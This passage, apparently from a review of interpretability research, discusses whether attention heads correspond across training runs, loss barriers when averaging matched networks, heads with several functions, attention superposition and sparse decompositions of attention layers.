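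The timing is approximate because the early checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, each about twice the one before. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott tracked only the highest value in the network, so the curves would not show whether one head took over the role from another partway through training.

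One head does seem to take over from another during training in some cases. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main release of the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling the first did the most damage early in training, while disabling the second did the most damage later.

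They also repeated the attention measurements on the nine seeds of this model. In every seed, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This may not be a separate case of consistent timing and varying location, because the two studies may have followed largely the same heads. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would.

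The seed studies also don't show that the heads perform the same function in every run. Trott measured only attention. Rivière and Trott tested causal effects by setting the heads' query and key matrices to zero, but only in the main releases of two models. In the smaller model, zeroing these matrices removed about a fifth of the model's ability to predict human judgements of meaning, beyond the effect of disabling other heads in the same layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, which has 16 times as many heads, the effect was about 30 times smaller.

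Trott distinguishes several ways heads from different networks can correspond. They can have the same function, emerge at the same time, be in the same place, interact with the same kinds of heads or occupy the same region of weight space. Previous-token heads emerge at similar times across networks, but their locations match only loosely, so whether two networks have "the same" head depends on which kind of correspondence one means.

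### The loss barrier between two networks

Another way to compare networks is to average their weights and test the result. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks, the *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two losses:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B) \Big]$$

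A barrier near zero means that every mixture works about as well as the originals. Two networks can contain the same units and still have a high barrier if those units aren't matched first, as the toy loss from the previous section, $(1 + ab)^2$, shows. One run ends with the weights $(1, -1)$ and another with $(-1, 1)$, and both have a loss of zero. Their average, $(0, 0)$, has a loss of 1. If we first swap the second network's two weights, the average is $(1, -1)$ and the loss stays at zero.

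Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models on a collection of books and measured the barrier between them. Each model had 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and a width of 512. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so each barrier corresponds to a factor by which averaging the models raises perplexity.

| Method | Loss barrier | Factor in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | 77 |
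| Matching by activations | 4.04 | 57 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 1.58 | 4.9 |
| Learned matching | 0.41 | 1.5 |

Weight matching uses the procedure described above and reorders the neurons in the feed-forward layers in a similar way. Learned matching starts from that result, then repeatedly mixes the two networks, measures the mixture's loss on text, and adjusts B's rotation and reorderings to lower that loss. These adjustments never change the function B computes. The permutation-only version, which can reorder the coordinates of the residual stream but not rotate them, did no better than weight matching. For small image classifiers, full learned matching reduced the barrier to zero.

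Li and Shen extended this to much larger models. Their method also adjusts the basis inside each head, and it transforms both networks instead of only one. They prove that transforming one network can achieve anything that transforming both can, so the benefit of transforming both must come from easier optimisation. The table gives the barriers between pairs of Pythia models on text from Wikipedia.

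| Parameters | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Li and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The barrier was also 0.18 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, but 1.53 for a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. In each Pythia pair, one network was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, so the two networks differ in training data as well as seed.

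Li and Shen describe the rise in loss at 160 million parameters as near zero, but its size depends on the baseline. The two networks had perplexities of 71 and 65, and the worst mixture had 82. Mixtures with nine tenths of one network and one tenth of the other had perplexities of 45 and 48, probably because the method trains the transformations on Wikipedia text, which adapts the mixtures to that text but can't change the original networks. The loss rises by about 0.60 from the best mixture to the worst.

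The mixtures also lose abilities that this text doesn't test. On a set of science questions, the original 410-million-parameter model answered 81.5% correctly, the matched mixture 60.0%, and the plain average 31.5%.

### What does a low barrier show about individual heads?

A low barrier does not by itself show that the two networks contain the same heads in a different order, because the improvement in these experiments came mostly from changes other than reordering heads. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching barely changed the pairing of heads set by weight matching. The barrier fell from 1.57 to 0.41 mainly because the method refined the rotation of the residual stream.

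Li and Shen kept the pairing of heads fixed throughout. For the 160-million-parameter models, the barrier was 6.04 before the other adjustments and 0.18 after them. Because the barrier changed this much while the pairing stayed the same, it is a poor measure of how well the heads correspond.

Li and Shen report that when they let the method change the pairing of heads, it didn't reassign any. The original pairing may have been right, but they also say that such reorderings are hard to optimise in large models. Gradient descent works by small steps, and swapping two heads is a large one, so a method of this kind could easily keep a wrong pairing.

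A wrong pairing might also do little harm. Many models can lose an eighth of their heads with hardly any effect on simple tests. If those heads have no counterpart in the other network, averaging them with unrelated heads may hurt performance no more than deleting them.

A correct pairing can also give a bad average. Suppose a head of width 1 has a value weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, while its partner has −2 and −3. Both have an OV product of 6, so they write the same thing. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged head writes nothing. Tran and colleagues criticise Theus and colleagues' method for overlooking such changes of basis. In Li and Shen's experiments, leaving out the adjustments for them on the OV side raised the barrier for the 160-million-parameter models from 0.18 to 0.37. Leaving out the QK adjustments made no difference in those models, but it did in an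 image model.

A more direct test would be to align the residual streams of networks A and B, then replace a head in A with its partner from B. One could compare the resulting rise in loss with the rise from inserting another head from the same layer of B. If the partner raises the loss much less, the two heads can substitute for each other. The test should use heads whose removal measurably raises the loss, because a dispensable head could be replaced by almost any other with little effect.

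### Fixing the numbers in advance

Designers could avoid the need for matching by making the slots in a layer different before training starts. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for single neurons. Some of each neuron's weights are the sum of a fixed part, which is the same in every run, and a learned part.

For example, suppose each neuron's weight is the sum of a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part is 1 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2, and the task needs one neuron with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1. If the neurons keep their fixed values, both learned parts are zero. If they swap values, the learned parts must be −2 and 2. Both arrangements compute the same function, but weight decay penalises large learned weights, so training tends to reach the first arrangement in every run. Networks trained this way can sometimes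 be averaged without first matching their neurons.

The fixed parts help only if they make a difference on the inputs the layer actually receives. For example, hiding a different pixel from each neuron in an image network does little to distinguish the neurons, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and a neuron can often reconstruct the missing one from those around it. Any neuron can still learn any role, so the numbering remains almost as arbitrary as before.

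## Is the single head the right unit to assign a role to?

Matching the heads of two networks one to one, or scoring heads individually, assumes that each head performs one function on its own. The assumption fails if one head performs several unrelated functions, or if a function is spread over several heads so that none of them performs it alone. Researchers have found clear examples of heads with several functions in real language models, but the evidence for functions spread across heads is mostly indirect.

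### Heads with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined an early head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described this head as part of a mechanism for measuring line length, because it attends from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a year to its beginning (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and from one part of a long word to an earlier part, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

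Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report a similar case in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed the heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small one at a time and tested the model on two unrelated tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing a web address. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both. A researcher who had tested only one task would have given the head a clear but incomplete role.

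The number of functions a head has also depends on how broadly one describes them. Luger and colleagues studied another head, known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. Their best guess is that the head has a single function in all these cases, which is to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. The internal signals for "relevant" differ between these cases, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head responds to them in the same way. In the line-length head, by contrast, the signals closest to those for years were all about years.

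*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also found some "general-purpose" heads. Making these heads attend more strongly to related words improved translation for several kinds of relation and for more than one language pair.

### A function that exists only in the sum

In the earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a single head that handled both phrases also promoted the wrong combinations. Two heads can solve this together. Suppose head 1 increases the margin between "mind" and "bay" by 5 times its attention to "keep", and head 2 decreases it by 5 times its own attention to "keep".

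| | After "keep … in" | After "keep … at" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention to "keep" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Head 2: attention to "keep" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Head 1: effect on the margin | +4 | +2 |
| Head 2: effect on the margin | −2 | −4 |
| Sum | +2 | −2 |

Head 1 favours "mind" after either preposition, and head 2 always favours "bay". Only their sum favours the right word in both cases.

With two phrases, the heads could divide the work more cleanly, each attending to "keep" after only one of the prepositions. But *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that this is impossible if there are more such phrases than heads. The heads' functions then overlap, an arrangement researchers call *attention superposition*.

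In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained 100,000 simple features to substitute for an attention layer, and each feature could use any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head's pattern, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also attended more often between words that seemed unrelated. The researchers considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

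But no one had yet traced a specific case. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

### Heads share information but use it differently

Heads with different functions may draw on much the same information. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models*, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) used linear maps to predict each head's queries, keys and values from those of a few reference heads in the same or earlier layers. For keys in Llama-3.1-8B, the maps had an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 with three reference heads and 0.76 with five. Many heads in Falcon3-10B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-32B were also predictable from two to five others. In a version of Llama with random weights, predicting one head's keys from another's gave an average $R^2$ below 0.05,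 so the pattern arises in training.

A head can be predictable from another head and still be needed. Suppose one head's key is $(1,0)$ for verbs and $(0,1)$ for names, and another head's key is $(0,1)$ for verbs and $(1,0)$ for names. Each key determines the other exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. But if both heads have the query $(1,0)$, the first attends to verbs and the second to names, so deleting either head removes something the other doesn't supply.

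Shaikh and colleagues also tested models that saved memory by storing the keys and values of only half the heads and rebuilding the rest when needed. All the heads still ran, but average accuracy on five tests fell by 4.5 points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. On six mathematics tests, rebuilding only keys lowered Llama's average by 2.0 points, and rebuilding only values lowered it by 4.3. Values, which carry the information a head passes on, therefore seem harder to replace than keys, which the head uses to choose where to attend.

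Part of the predictability may come from the residual stream. All heads in a layer read the same vectors, and if these vary mainly along a few directions, even heads with unrelated key matrices will have predictable keys. One could test this by applying random key matrices to a trained model's residual stream. The results for values fit this explanation, since the heads' values were partly predictable even though their value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training.

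Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) found overlap in the weights themselves. In *Multi-Head Attention*, they added up the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer of BERT. About a third of the dimensions accounted for almost all of the sum, although the individual heads' matrices showed no such concentration. They concluded that heads choose where to attend using many of the same features.

They then designed a layer in which all heads share one query matrix and one key matrix. Each head $h$ has only a list of weights $m_h$, which determines how much each shared dimension $k$ counts towards its scores:

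$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_k m_{h,k}\, (W_Q x_i)_k\, (W_K x_j)_k$$

An ordinary layer is the special case in which $m_h$ is 1 for the head's own dimensions and 0 for all others. On English-to-German translation, an ordinary model with 512 query and key dimensions per layer scored 27.40 BLEU. With 128 dimensions, a model with the shared design also scored 27.40, while an ordinary model scored 26.89.

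Each head in the shared design still has its own weights $m_h$, value matrix and block of the output projection. The experiment therefore shows that heads don't need separate features for choosing positions, but it doesn't show that they can do without separate attention patterns.

### Decomposing what heads write

Kissane and colleagues looked for units in a layer's output without assuming that each belongs to one head. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each vector from a few of them. If $r$ is the stacked results of all the heads in a layer, then

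$$r \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_k$ are the learned directions, and most of the activations $f_k$ are zero for any given token. Each direction with its activation is called a feature. In GPT-2 small, about 20 or fewer features were active on average in each layer, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of those they sampled.

Each direction has one piece per head, and the length of each piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. If two heads' pieces have lengths 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the two heads' shares are 75% and 25%.

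Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest shares for each of the model's 144 heads. They found only 14 heads in which all ten were closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. This estimate depends on people judging which features are related, which can be difficult, as with the multiple-choice head.

Wang and colleagues had found that some heads in the name task pass on information about the position of the repeated name, but not how they represent it. The features suggested that they represent whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the relevant layers' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the margin relative to zero ablation. Changing only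 "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

### Replacing heads with thousands of smaller units

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer writes, but not why its heads attend where they do. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains Lorsa, a replacement for the whole attention layer. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at each token. Each unit has an OV matrix of rank 1, so it can write in only one direction.

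These units can split what looks like a single operation at the level of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, three units retrieve the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He and colleagues also traced the Pythia units back to the original heads. For each unit, they counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of its output. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. (Their main text puts the share spread over several heads at only about 25%.)

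A unit may span two heads because both do the same thing, rather than because of superposition. One Lorsa unit, for example, predicts "you" when it recognises a repeated phrase. Two heads contribute to it about equally, and both are induction heads.

The same caution applies to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a layer's weights into components that can span multiple heads. Most of them do, including components for attending to the previous token. But several ordinary previous-token heads could produce such a component, so confirming superposition would require showing that the heads involved have no clear function individually.

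Other recent methods keep heads separate and look for parts within each one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split a head's query and key space into interpretable low-rank parts. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies an image model, trains a separate sparse encoder for each head so that the features of different heads don't mix.

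*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights of GPT-2 small and shows why parts of a head can matter. In the name task, head 8.6 helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Three components of its output strongly affect where one name mover attends, but a fourth, which promotes female pronouns, has little effect on it. It is therefore too coarse to say that the name mover uses "the output of head 8.6".

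Units can also be too small. Luger and colleagues note that methods with rank-1 outputs split copying into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this word comes next by induction", each for a different word. An induction head performs the same operation on all these words, so the head is a better unit for describing that operation than hundreds of features.

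### The case for heads

One advantage of heads is that the architecture defines them, so anyone who opens a model's weights finds the same heads. Their outputs also add up exactly to the layer's output. Sparse decompositions depend on how researchers train them and leave an error, which was about 11% of the variance in one set of Lorsa tests. The layer's function also determines each head's QK and OV matrices, as long as no two heads share a QK matrix. But designers usually choose the width of a head for convenience, so a function may not fit exactly into one head.

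A stronger argument is that each head has its own softmax. If a head attends more to one token, it must attend less to others, so its functions compete for attention in a way that functions in different heads don't. Experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that a layer needs about as many attention patterns as it has heads. Lorsa's units share query and key matrices in groups, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it had fewer groups than the original layer had heads. Accuracy also dropped when these matrices were narrower than those of the original heads.

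The selective effects of ablation also support treating the head as the unit, and heads that seem redundant can turn out to differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 attends to the expected next word after one repeated word, while head 5.1 mostly does so only after at least two. When they edited real examples with a longer repeated phrase so that only one word still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

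A head with several functions can still be a useful unit. It can write in many directions, so later layers can distinguish its functions without help from other heads. Luger and colleagues contrast this with a single neuron, which writes in only one direction. Having several functions mainly complicates ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does.

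### What would favour each unit?

The head is the right unit for a function if one description predicts where the head attends and what it writes across ordinary text, not only on the task researchers used to find it. Removing part of the head's output should also weaken the function in all cases, not eliminate it in only some.

Smaller units would be better than whole heads if researchers could split a head into parts that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the head. Luger and colleagues propose this test for their line-length head. If the splitting method found the same parts when retrained with a different seed, those parts would be less likely to be artefacts of its training.

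The interaction between ablations can help show whether heads work as a group. It is the loss from removing both heads minus the sum of the losses from removing each one. In the "keep" example, removing either head makes the model get one of the two phrases wrong. Removing both leaves it guessing, so it still gets one phrase wrong on average. The interaction is therefore $1 - (1+1) = -1$. If each head handled one phrase by itself, removing one would leave the model guessing only on that head's phrase, for an average loss of 0.5, and the interaction would be $1 - (0.5 + 0.5) = 0$.

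A negative interaction between two heads does not by itself show that the group is the right unit, because a task may need both heads even if each has a clear function. The case for treating the group as the unit would be strong if, in addition, no description of either head alone predicted that head's behaviour, but a simple description of their sum predicted their combined behaviour.
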